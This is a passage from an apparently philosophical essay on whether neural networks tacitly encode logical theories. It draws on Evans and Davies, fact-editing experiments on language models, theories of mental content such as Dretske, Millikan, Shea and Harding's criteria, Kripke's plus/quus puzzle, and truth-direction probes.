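Evans's tests concern learning and loss. A speaker with the dictionary could meet all twenty words in ten well-chosen sentences and then understand the other ninety, if they could work out what each word contributed. A speaker with the phrasebook would have to learn each sentence separately. If illness or forgetting destroyed the dictionary speaker's grasp of "a", they would stop understanding ten sentences at once. Davies added a test of revision, which can also distinguish the dictionary from the templates. Suppose that joining a name to a predicate came to mean that the predicate is false of the thing named. A dictionary speaker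 could adapt by changing one axiom, while a template speaker would have to change ten.

Evans did not think that speakers believe these axioms. Wright explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous might avoid it, warn the family, or slip it to an enemy, depending on what else the person believes and wants. The rat only avoids the food. Likewise, a tacit grasp of "a denotes John" is used only to work out what sentences containing "a" mean. The blog post concludes that such a state is not knowledge of any kind, because it has no connection to reasons or justification. The tests concern only causes, so they do not depend on whether the state counts as knowledge.

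### The same tests on a network

Now suppose that a network translates the 100 sentences into English. Each theory predicts how many translations will change when an engineer alters one part of the network:

| Operation | Phrasebook | Dictionary | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component for one axiom | 1 | 10 for a word, 100 for the rule | 10 for a word |
| Retrain on one sentence, so that "a" now means Mary | 1 | 10 | 10 |
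| Edit one component so that its sentences become denials | 1 | 100, by editing the rule | 10, by editing a predicate |

Removal is the weakest of these tests. Davies imagined a speaker who stores the phrasebook in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, one for each sentence. The cells depend on two kinds of nutrient, and a failure in the supply wipes out the same ten sentences that losing a word would. Yet the speaker still has only the phrasebook. Davies argued that the nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells.

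A network could have the same structure. Suppose it has ten neurons for the names, ten for the predicates, and 100 cells that each contain a finished translation. A cell becomes active when both its name neuron and predicate neuron are on. Removing the neuron for "a" destroys ten translations, as the dictionary predicts. Even an interchange intervention, the usual test for causal abstraction, gives the predicted result, because turning off "a" and turning on "b" selects the translation of the sentence with "b". But if an engineer rewrites one cell so that "Fa" means "Mary is bald", the translations of the other nine sentences with "a" still mention John.

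The retraining test can also give the wrong result. Ordinary training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error, so a network with a dictionary may memorise the new sentence as an exception. The engineer would then see only one translation change and wrongly infer a phrasebook. The reverse error is also possible, because a large change to the weights can disturb sentences unrelated to the edit. Repeating the test with several sentences and editing methods helps, as does checking that the ten sentences change correctly, with "Mary" in place of "John" in each. The blog post raises the possibility of a misleading structure for revision as well, similar to the nutrients. Davies would need a full account of what makes a causal process sensitive to information, and the post expresses doubt that he can give one.

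### Wright's objections

Wright agrees that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but denies that it favours the dictionary. We could keep the phrasebook and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence with "a", which describes the same causal pattern without any axiom about what "a" denotes. The blog post reports Alexander Miller's reply that a theory whose success depends on delivering the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. The two descriptions differ over whether the component is about John, but they predict the same effects when an engineer removes or edits it, so no pattern of loss will settle the question.

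Wright also noticed that Evans describes only twenty states, although the dictionary has twenty-one axioms, one for each word and a rule for combining them. Evans defines a grasp of "a" as a state that leads the speaker to judge sentences with "a" correctly, given a grasp of the predicate. Anyone who has such states for all twenty words already knows how to combine them, so the rule needs no state of its own. This is a serious problem for Evans's version, which cannot separate the dictionary from the templates. The revision test does better, at least in a network, because a single component may or may not control how all the words combine.

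The definition is also circular, since Evans explains a grasp of names through a grasp of predicates, and vice versa. Wright concedes that this reflects how we ordinarily think of understanding a word, but wants a better account of the disposition.

Wright proposes treating a theory of meaning like a theory of how pigeons find their way home. We write a program that would do the job and then ask how the bird's nervous system embodies it. Nothing guarantees that each axiom of the program has its own physical state. If Wright is right, a network might use the dictionary even though no component corresponds to "a", and an engineer who removed components one at a time would never find the dictionary.

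### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that in some networks we cannot even ask which stored proposition was at work. They trained a network to judge sixteen propositions about animals. It had sixteen inputs, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, followed by four hidden neurons and one output. Training stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The animals and features make 21 combinations, of which five were not in the training set:

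| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The trained network also judged "cats have legs" true and "cats have scales" false, although neither was in the training set.

On the ordinary view of the mind, each belief is a separate state that can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this with Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume that there is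 a fact about which he used.

Ramsey and colleagues found nothing in their network that could play this role. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, giving the network 68 weights and 5 biases. Many of these contribute to every answer, and each helps to encode many propositions. They then trained another network on the same sixteen propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the added proposition. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them, much as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

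The comparison between the two networks is weak evidence, because two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random weights would usually differ throughout as well. A more informative test would be to start from the first network, teach it the seventeenth proposition, and look for the smallest change to the weights that leaves the other sixteen answers unchanged.

The two extra answers also bear on which axioms the network holds. All sixteen training answers follow from a short theory: dogs and cats have the first four features in the table and lack the other three, while fish have the last three and lack the first four. This theory also implies the network's answers about cats' legs and scales, which a list of the sixteen propositions doesn't cover. The input codes for any two of the three animals differ in exactly four of their eight places, so the result isn't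 explained by cats having a code more like that of dogs. Still, random guessing would get two yes-or-no answers right a quarter of the time. Even if the network got all 21 combinations right, its answers might fit the short theory without the network using it. To find out whether it uses the theory, we could look for a hidden pattern that distinguishes fish from the other animals, change it, and see whether all seven answers about the animal reverse.

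### Spread out but separable

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists replied that the separate states exist but are hard to see. Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, suggested looking at the activations of the hidden neurons. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), which is a point in a four-dimensional space, and every other proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last: most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has an activation pattern only while it processes an input, and only one at a time.

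Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested a similar view, in which the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last, but object that the dispositions for different propositions are inseparable, so one cannot be active while another is idle. They concede that they have not proved a hidden system of separate states impossible, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* questions the argument's last step with an analogy. Physics does not vindicate our ordinary idea of tables and chairs, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables and chairs.

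In some networks the dispositions are separable even though every weight serves several of them. Take a memory with two inputs, one output and the weights $W = (1, 2)$. The Eiffel Tower has the input pattern (1, 1) and the Brandenburg Gate has (1, −1). A positive output means Paris and a negative one means Berlin. The outputs are

$$1 + 2 = 3 \ \text{ for the tower}, \qquad 1 - 2 = -1 \ \text{ for the gate}.$$

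Both weights affect both answers, so neither weight stores either fact. But we can write the weights as a sum:

$$(1, 2) = (1.5,\ 1.5) + (-0.5,\ 0.5).$$

The first part contributes 3 when the input is the tower and 0 when it is the gate. The second contributes 0 for the tower and −1 for the gate. Each fact has its own part, which is active for only one of the two questions, as Clouseau's beliefs are supposed to be.

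An engineer can also edit one fact without touching the other. If $k$ is the input pattern for the fact and $v^*$ is the new output, the change is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\mathsf T}}{k^{\mathsf T}k}.$$

To move the tower to Berlin, we set $v^* = -3$. The formula subtracts 3 from each weight, which gives $(-2, -1)$. The output for the tower is now −3, and the output for the gate is still −1. The edit also moves a slightly different description of the tower, with the pattern (1.2, 0.9), from Paris to Berlin, because its output goes from 3 to −3.3.

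This works neatly because the two input patterns are at right angles. Overlapping patterns interfere, and a four-dimensional space has room for only four patterns at right angles. The four hidden neurons in the network of Ramsey and colleagues therefore cannot keep sixteen propositions fully separate this way. Their conclusion may hold for that network, but it does not follow merely from the information being spread over many weights.

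### Editing facts in a language model

Present-day language models give engineers many more dimensions to work with. Budding uses editing experiments from 2022 by Meng and colleagues to argue that such models can have tacit knowledge. Davies had denied that networks with distributed representations could have it, because he required all inputs about the same thing to share some physical property that would send them through the same mechanism. In such networks, the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs from the one in "drinking coffee". Budding requires only that inputs with similar meanings have nearby patterns. The memory with two weights shows why this can be enough, since the edit carried over to a nearby description of the tower.

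Meng and colleagues worked on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted its activations until it no longer gave the right answer to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restored them piece by piece until the answer came back. This pointed to certain middle layers, which they treated as a memory that takes a pattern for the subject and returns its properties. They then changed the weights of one such layer using rank-one model editing, a more elaborate version of the edit above.

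If a model stored each wording of a fact separately, the edit would change the answer to only one prompt. If all the wordings depended on a shared component, the edit would change the answer to every wording and leave other facts alone. Budding reports results close to the second pattern, with most edits carrying over to paraphrases and most unrelated answers staying the same. Budding calls this compelling but preliminary evidence of a shared mechanism.

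It is less clear whether the edits changed the place where the model had stored the fact. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layers the first step had picked out. The model may hold several copies of a fact, or the edit may add a new fact that overrides the old one later in the computation. Budding takes the result to mean that the method may not reliably locate the shared component. Redundancy also affects the removal test, because removing one of two copies may not change any answers.

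Paraphrases only show that different wordings of $A$ have something in common, not whether the model derives $B$ from $A$ or stores it separately. One of Meng and colleagues' examples goes beyond paraphrase. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The model may have derived this from the tower's new location, or the word "Berlin" may simply have made "Brandenburg Gate" more likely.

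A more direct test is to edit the city and ask for the tower's country, then undo the edit, change the country, and ask for the city. In the chained network, turning off $A$ turns off $B$, but turning off $B$ leaves $A$ on. In the unchained network, neither affects the other. If a language model answers "Berlin" when asked for the city but still puts the tower in France, it has kept $B$ as a separate fact, at least for that question. If it answers "Germany" when asked for the country, the engineer should repeat the test with an invented city whose country the model learns only from a separate edit, so that it cannot rely on a familiar association between the two names.

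## What fixes the meaning: use, function and the possibility of error

Editing one fact and watching the others shows how a network's states depend on one another, but not what they are about. We can jointly change what a theory's names and relations refer to, as with Ann, Bob and Cal, without changing any logical connection. Philosophers' theories of content try to explain why a physical state means one thing and not another. They differ most in how they explain mistakes. If a network breaks one rule of a theory, it may be applying that theory badly, or it may be following a slightly different theory perfectly.

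Geiger and colleagues raise the question for the same-or-different task, using one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. In the algorithm for this task, $B_2$ is 1 when the two faces have the same expression. The match state is whichever hidden activation pattern stands for $B_2 = 1$. Suppose the network takes photographs as input, and engineers run it on 1,000 pairs of faces, half of them matching. The match state occurs for all 500 matching pairs and for ten mismatched pairs, the only mismatched pairs photographed in dim light.

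If the match state means that the faces have the same expression, it is wrong ten times, but if it means that they have the same expression or the light is dim, it is always right. It might also be about the photographs rather than the faces, and mean only that certain pixels stand in a certain relation.

### Information

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Dim mismatched pairs cause the match state, so they would belong to its content, and it could not be wrong about them. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake adds another "or" to the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that the problem also arises without mistakes. If Mick talks about his childhood dog and this reminds Scott of a cat he once had, Scott's thought is about a cat, even though talk of a dog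 caused it.

Fred Dretske's 1981 theory of information relies on probabilities instead. A state indicates a condition if, given the state and suitable background circumstances, the probability of the condition is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, provided that only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels start ringing them, it no longer does. For the match state, the probabilities are

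$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{on}) = \frac{500}{510} \approx 0.98, \qquad P(\text{match or dim} \mid \text{on}) = 1.$$

By Dretske's standard, the match state indicates that the faces match or the light is dim, but it does not indicate that the faces match. Mutual information, which measures how much observing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another on average, is more lenient but ranks the two in the same order. The match state carries about 1 bit of information about whether the faces match or the light is dim, and about 0.93 bits about whether the faces match. If a state's content were whatever it carries most information about, the network would never make a mistake.

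Robert Cummins makes a more general objection in *Interpretational Semantics*. The computational theory of mind uses representations to explain how a system gets into states that vary with the world, so representing the world cannot just consist in varying with it.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the disjunction problem to a popular claim about large networks. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that as networks improve, they increasingly treat the same inputs as similar, and suggested that the networks were converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity between networks cannot determine what any state represents. Two networks might both have a match state that comes on in dim light, and comparing them would not tell us whether both were making the same mistake. Landau and Keren also report that Gröger and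 colleagues (2026) corrected for the greater number of chance similarities in larger networks and found that much of the convergence disappeared.

### What a state is for

Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, because a thing can fail to perform its function, as when a diseased pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin. Karen Neander's 1991 definition explains functions by natural selection. Roughly, an organ's function is what organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused that type of organ to be selected. Theories that derive content from functions of this kind are called teleosemantic.

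Functions do not always determine a single content. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which takes them down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented the surroundings if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but have worked correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria reach the sediment by following the field.

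The match state likewise detects expressions through pixels. Dretske's answer for the bacteria was that a state represents the more distant condition only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. Suppose our network also learns to compare expressions from voice recordings. Its match state now responds to certain patterns of pixels or sound, and further training could add new patterns indefinitely, but sameness of expression would still be what they all had in common. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so its list of patterns is finite. Likewise, a network's list stops growing when engineers freeze its weights.

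Ruth Millikan looks instead at the consumer of a representation, the system that uses it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls. The content of a call is the circumstance in which the other monkeys' response would help them survive. In our network, the consumers are the later layers, which turn the match state into the answer "alike" or "not alike". The answer "alike" is right only if the faces match, so the match state's content is "these faces match", and the ten dim pairs are errors.

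Neander puts more weight on the producer and identifies a state's content with what the producing system has the function of responding to. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that theorists of this kind usually deny that an uncooperative environment can cause misrepresentation. On this view, if the early layers process the dim photographs exactly as training shaped them to process such pixels, nothing has malfunctioned and the match state has not misrepresented anything. Two theories based on selected functions therefore disagree about the same ten photographs, even though they agree on the network's history.

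### Explaining success at a task

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines functions with information. As Harding explains the theory, it starts from a task function, an outcome that the system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists Shea's three stabilising processes: natural selection, contributing to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. A state then represents the condition whose correlation with that state helps to explain how the system performs its task. (Besides correlations, Shea allows structural correspondences, such as the one between a rat's internal map and its surroundings.)

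Suppose the engineers trained the network by rewarding correct answers about expressions. The match state correlates more closely with "match or dim" than with "match", but the closer correlation explains none of the network's success, because the network gives wrong answers for the dim mismatched pairs. The correlation with pixel patterns explains success only because those patterns usually occur with matching expressions. On Shea's theory, the state therefore represents matching expressions and is wrong ten times.

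Now suppose the engineers had trained and used the network, with the same weights, to flag pairs that either match or are too dark to judge. The match state would then mean "match or dim" and would never be wrong. Shea's theory is therefore more precise than a theory based on information alone, but the precision comes from the task, which we cannot determine from the activations.

### Roles and whole-system interpretation

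According to conceptual role semantics, which Ned Block defended in 1986, a state's content comes from its role in perception, reasoning and action. Geiger and colleagues take a similar approach to the hidden neurons, without claiming that the role determines all of the content. They assume that the inputs already stand for shapes and facial expressions, and the output for yes or no. The neurons that have the role of $B_2$ then get the content "these two faces have the same expression".

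Without that assumption, the role establishes much less. The match state is active when two inputs are equal and helps determine the output. It would have the same role if the inputs came from two coin tosses. A defender can extend the role beyond the network to include the faces. Block called this a "long-armed" role. Harding reports Block's argument that such a theory has two parts, an internal role and a separate account of reference. That account must then deal with dim photographs, as the other theories must.

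In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis both asked how someone could work out all of a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together, given only facts that don't already mention them. Davidson's main principle, charity, is that a good interpretation makes the person largely rational and right about the world. Daniel Dennett's test is whether we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, as we do when we play against a chess computer.

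Our network can be interpreted in two ways. On the first interpretation, its goal is to report whether two pairs are alike, but it mistakes dim mismatched faces for matching ones. On the second, its goal is more complicated and it always succeeds. If charity meant only minimising mistakes, it would favour the second. Interpreters usually also prefer goals that make sense, which favours the first, but then they have to explain why that goal makes more sense for a network. These theories also apply only indirectly to a hidden state, since two networks with very different insides might behave alike and so be given the same interpretation.

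Frances Egan doubts that content of this kind belongs to the computational theory. On her account, the theory specifies a mathematical function, in this case whether $x_3 = x_4$. "These faces match" is a gloss that connects the function to the ability we want to explain. A psychologist studying face recognition has a good reason to prefer this gloss to "match or dim", because it makes the ten dim pairs failures that need explaining. A researcher interested in the camera might choose a gloss about pixels. If Egan is right, the network can encode the logical form of a theory about faces, but whoever is explaining the network supplies the interpretation that makes the theory about faces.

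### Is content part of the computation?

Shagrir holds a semantic view of computation, on which a state's content helps determine which computation a system performs. We therefore cannot always identify the computation first and add the meaning later. Shagrir reaches this view by asking what distinguishes computers from stomachs and washing machines. A stomach's state carries information about recent meals, and equations can describe digestion, which runs without regard to meaning, so none of these features is enough to make a system a computer. Shagrir concludes that we describe the brain as a computer because we want to explain how it performs tasks we define by their content, such as reaching for an object it sees. The explanation works when mathematical relations among the brain's signals correspond to relations among the things those signals represent.

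Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski defend the mechanistic view, on which computation doesn't require content. A computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform its states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states. A stomach isn't a computer because its function depends on the chemistry of food, whereas a computer's rule could in principle be carried out in other materials. d'Avila Garcez and Odense summarise the view as requiring that the relations among the physical parts preserve the relations among the parts of the computation.

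A mechanist can say a lot about the match state without mentioning faces. In the hand-built network for the same-or-different task, the later layers respond to whether two hidden neurons are equal, which is a reason to group the activations into "equal" and "unequal". But whether the part computes sameness or difference depends on which group counts as 1. The mechanist can treat the two descriptions as labels for one mechanism, as with the device that computes AND or OR. Even if the mechanistic view is right about computation, this isn't enough to show that the network encodes a logical theory, because a sentence has to be true in one of the two states and false in the other.

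### Harding's three criteria

Harding does not try to choose among these theories. She takes three conditions that many of them share and turns them into tests for a network. The network performs a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | How to test it |
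|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property. | Train a probe to predict the property, and check it on new inputs. |
| Use | The network uses that information to perform the task. | Remove the information, change nothing else, and see if the outputs get worse. |
| Misrepresentation | The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. | Change what the activations indicate, or correct it, and see how the outputs respond. |

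In one example, Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, has been trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To assess that explanation, we need to know whether BERT represents parts of speech and what it would mean for BERT to get one wrong.

The second criterion is the hardest to test, because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding's solution is to use every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. The set might include only linear probes, for instance, or only the smallest ones that do the job. If $h$ is the original activation vector and $a(h)$ the altered one, the intervention has to make every such probe $g$ less certain:

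$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a probe was 98% confident that two faces matched, its entropy was about 0.14 bits. An intervention that leaves it at 50% raises the entropy to 1 bit. The intervention should also preserve other information. In "The man with the children waves at us", a model might use both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence. If erasing the number also scrambled the structure, a wrong verb would not show which of them the model had used.

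These criteria rule out many bad claims. If a probe can read the colour of the wallpaper from the hidden layer but removing that information never changes an answer, the network does not represent the wallpaper's colour for this task. But "match" and "match or dim" both meet the criteria. The match state carries a lot of information about each, and an intervention that erases one will largely erase the other. Under either reading, the state could also misrepresent, since an engineer could turn it off while the input showed two smiling faces in good light. Geiger and colleagues use an intervention like this to show that $B_2$ can misrepresent.

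The measure of good outputs separates the two contents. If the ten dim pairs are labelled mismatched, the network's answers to them are wrong, and "match" explains the failures. Harding stipulates the task to avoid the question of whether a network's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts her criteria in its definition of representation.

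*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that making representation relative to a task loses too much generality. This is a real drawback, since someone who reuses the network for another task would have to establish again what its states represent. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure. That seems worse than the loss of generality. If only information and use fix the meaning, "match or dim" fits at least as well as "match", and nobody could say that the network had made a mistake. It would be better to strengthen the criterion by requiring researchers to state in advance which inputs would count as errors.

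### Training and luck

If functions help to fix content, a network's functions must come from somewhere, and training is the obvious candidate. Training keeps what works, as natural selection does, but it calculates which changes to the weights would reduce the error instead of relying on random variation.

This difference probably does not matter. On Larry Wright's 1976 analysis, a thing has a function if it is there because of one of its effects. The weights behind the match state are there because they reduce the error, however the algorithm arrived at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Justin Garson's proposal that selection can occur without reproduction, when some parts of a system persist and others don't. In any case, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that on Shea's theory, learning can supply content without selection.

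It is harder to say which functions training supplies. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) relays Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate. If every photograph in the training set was well lit, "match" and "match or dim" gave the same answer each time, and the error signal could not have favoured either. A defender of selected functions can reply that the answers were right because the faces matched, and that dim light never played a part. Like Shea, the defender is appealing to an explanation, because a record of what the network did in training would fit both contents.

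The kind of training matters too. Our network learned from labels for facial expressions, so its success depended on faces. A network trained only to predict missing words could complete "the two faces look" without depending on any face to succeed. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) says it is arguably difficult to see how such training could supply functions directed at the world.

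The hand-built network for the same-or-different task has 36 weights, each of which is −1, −0.99, 0 or 1. Suppose a program picks each weight at random from those four values and happens to produce exactly this network. The chance of that is 1 in $4^{36}$, or about 1 in $4.7 \times 10^{21}$. Suppose also that engineers have trained a network that has the same 36 weights. The random and trained networks give the same outputs for every input and respond identically to every intervention.

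Davidson described a human version of this case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact physical copy of a man, called Swampman. If content depends on a history of selection, Swampman's states have none when he first appears, and neither do those of the lucky network. The network would then be unable to misrepresent a pair of faces, because its states would not be for anything. *Making AI Intelligible* calls this an arguably bad result. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but allows him to acquire it by learning from feedback. Dennett's test and theories based on internal role both give the two networks the same content immediately. Dretske's original theory does too, provided that both networks receive the same kinds of photographs.

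The lucky network's states would lack a function only if nobody had tested the network. An engineer who generated random networks until one passed a test would have selected it for its behaviour, and so given its states a function.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez's definition of a semantic encoding includes the network, the map and the aggregation, but not the network's past, so the lucky network encodes whatever its twin does. History can still matter to meaning. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in its history, and it still isn't money. We can predict what the network will do without knowing where its weights came from, but their history matters when we want to call one of its answers a mistake.

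### Plus, quus and one wrong answer

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks what makes it true that someone has always meant addition by "plus". Suppose the person has never added a number as large as 57. Everything they have done also fits another function, which Kripke called quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

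When asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. The sceptic suggests that this doesn't fit the person's earlier use of "+", and that the answer should have been 5.

Kripke argued that a person's past disposition to answer 125 doesn't fix what they meant by "plus", because nobody has dispositions for numbers too long to read, and people are disposed to make mistakes. If everything a person would say fixed what they meant, someone who always forgot to carry in certain sums would mean a different function by "plus" and would never be wrong.

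The first of these objections has little force for a network with a finite set of inputs. If the network accepts only numbers from 0 to 99, we can run all 10,000 pairs and find out whether it computes plus or quus. The second applies in full. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that follows an algorithm almost perfectly but treats one mismatched pair as a match. To see the problem in a small case, let faces smile, frown or look neutral, and suppose the match state responds to the nine possible pairs as follows:

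| | Second smiles | Second neutral | Second frowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First smiles** | on | off | off |
| **First neutral** | off | on | on |
| **First frowns** | off | off | on |

Let $\mathrm{Same}(x, y)$ be true when the match state is on. In one theory, $\mathrm{Same}$ holds exactly when two faces have the same expression. The network gets eight of the nine pairs right by that theory. A second theory adds an exception for a neutral face followed by a frown, and by that theory the network gets all nine right.

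Under a distributed-atoms map, each pair fixes one atom, and intersecting all nine leaves a single interpretation, the one with the exception. By Odense and d'Avila Garcez's definition, the network semantically encodes the theory with the exception and isn't even a neural model of the simpler theory. Whenever a network departs from one theory, their definition assigns it another that it satisfies, provided the map yields a consistent interpretation. Fidelity measures record how far the network is from the simpler theory, but we can't tell from a score of 8/9 whether the ninth answer was a mistake.

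Theories of content give different answers:

| What fixes the content | Is the ninth answer a mistake? |
|---|---|
| Information alone | No. The state reliably indicates "same expression, or neutral then frowning". |
| Selected function | Yes, if the state is there because it detected matching expressions. |
| Shea's task functions | Yes, if the task is to compare expressions and that correlation explains the successes. |
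| Actual role in the network | No. The exception is part of the role. |
| Interpretation of the whole system | It depends on how the interpreter weighs accuracy against simple, sensible goals. |
| Egan's gloss | Yes, for someone explaining how the network compares expressions. |

On the selected-function view, whether the network's answer for the ninth pair is a mistake depends on what happened in training, even though the weights could be identical in all three of the following cases. If the engineers labelled the pair "different" and the network failed to learn it, the answer is clearly a mistake. If someone mislabelled the pair "same" and the network learned that label, then training favoured the exception, and on a strict view of selected functions the answer is correct, though the engineers would call it wrong. If the pair never came up in training, we face the same problem as with the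 dim photographs.

Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for ascribing the simpler algorithm to a network that doesn't quite follow it. A larger system that includes the network may treat the exceptional answer as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the simpler algorithm describes the behavior the network is moving toward. The simpler algorithm may also better predict what the network will do with new inputs.

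Kripke had already argued that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone means only if there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about, and the sceptic denies that there is one. Lewis's appeal to naturalness would favour addition over quus. Anyone who finds naturalness too mysterious can rely on correction, which is easier to check. An engineer can look for a later component that detects and reverses the exceptional answer, or continue training with the original labels and see whether the exception disappears. If nothing in the network or its surroundings corrects the ninth answer, calling it a mistake only reflects what we wanted from the network.

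### Does the encoding help the network learn?

d'Avila Garcez and Odense propose a practical criterion. They take from Shea the idea that a computation should benefit the organism that performs it. A brain that encoded WordStar would gain nothing from it. In the same way, they argue, we should care about an encoding if it affects how well the network can learn its data. They admit that nobody has yet produced general conditions for this, but they analyse a simple case.

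Suppose that training always ends in some model of the labelled examples, and that $P(M)$ is the probability of ending in the model $M$. The engineers want the network to reach one of these in particular, $M_{true}$. They add background knowledge $L'$, which is true in $M_{true}$. If the only effect of $L'$ is to rule out the models that violate it, the new probability is

$$P'(M_{true}) = \frac{P(M_{true})}{P(M \vDash L')},$$

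where $P(M \vDash L')$ is the probability that training would have ended in a model of $L'$ anyway.

Take the nine pairs of faces again, and label only six of them. The unlabelled pairs are neutral–smiling, neutral–frowning and frowning–neutral. Each could be "same" or "different", so $2^3 = 8$ models fit the labels. If they are equally likely, the network has a 1/8 chance of learning the right one. Now add the rule that $\mathrm{Same}$ is symmetric:

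$$\forall x\, \forall y\; (\mathrm{Same}(x, y) \to \mathrm{Same}(y, x)).$$

Smiling–neutral is labelled "different", so neutral–smiling must be different too. The other two unlabelled pairs must share the same answer. That leaves two models, so the rule raises the chance of learning the right one from 1/8 to 1/2. An irrelevant rule would leave the chance at 1/8, so relevance is a matter of degree under this criterion.

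But equally useful theories can have different contents. Two narrower sentences could replace the symmetry rule, one stating that neutral–smiling is "different" and the other that neutral–frowning and frowning–neutral have the same answer. Together with the labels, they rule out the same six models and so help exactly as much, but they don't entail that $\mathrm{Same}$ is symmetric in general. A list of the three missing answers would be even more useful, since it would raise the chance to 1, but it would leave nothing to learn. d'Avila Garcez and Odense therefore want the background knowledge to be as small as possible.

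Usefulness doesn't determine what the predicate is about, either. The symmetry rule is also true of "has a different expression from" and "is the same person as", and it could help a network learn either relation. The criterion works well for ruling out encodings that do nothing, such as WordStar in the wall, but it provides no way to choose among those that help.

The calculation also assumes that adding $L'$ leaves the relative chances of the remaining models unchanged. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that in practice, extra rules can alter training in unpredictable ways and may even make the right model harder to reach. They suggest also assuming that training favours simple models, measuring a model's complexity by the length of the shortest knowledge base that has it as its only model. If each extra symbol halved the probability, for example, a model whose exception took four more symbols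 to state would be one-sixteenth as likely as the model without it. An engineer would then have good reason to expect plus instead of quus from a network that has seen only small sums. The expectation could still be wrong, and the engineer would have to run the network on 68 and 57 to find out.

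## Applying the tests to language models: truth, negation and inference

A language model predicts how a text continues, and it can often predict better if it registers whether a sentence is true. Several research groups report that language models have internal states that represent truth values. If so, those states should obey logic. A sentence and its negation should get opposite values, and a conjunction should get the value "true" only when both its parts do.

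To claim that a language model's states encode a logical theory, we need a map from states to sets of interpretations. Given a fixed input sentence $S$, the network produces one set of activations. A formula turns some of these activations into a truth value for $S$, and we map the state to the set of all interpretations in which $S$ has that value. Each state fixes the truth value of only its own input sentence, so we combine states by intersecting their sets, and a single contradiction makes the intersection empty. Suppose the formula is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, and we apply it to 1,000 sentences and their negations. The chance that every pair gets opposite values is about two in a billion. Nobody expects a language model to pass that test, so the useful questions are how closely its states obey logic and whether they represent truth at all.

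### Probes and random labels

The formula usually comes from a probe. In the simplest kind, a researcher takes the vector $h$ of one layer's activations at the end of each sentence, and adjusts a vector of weights $w$ until $w \cdot h$ is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction.

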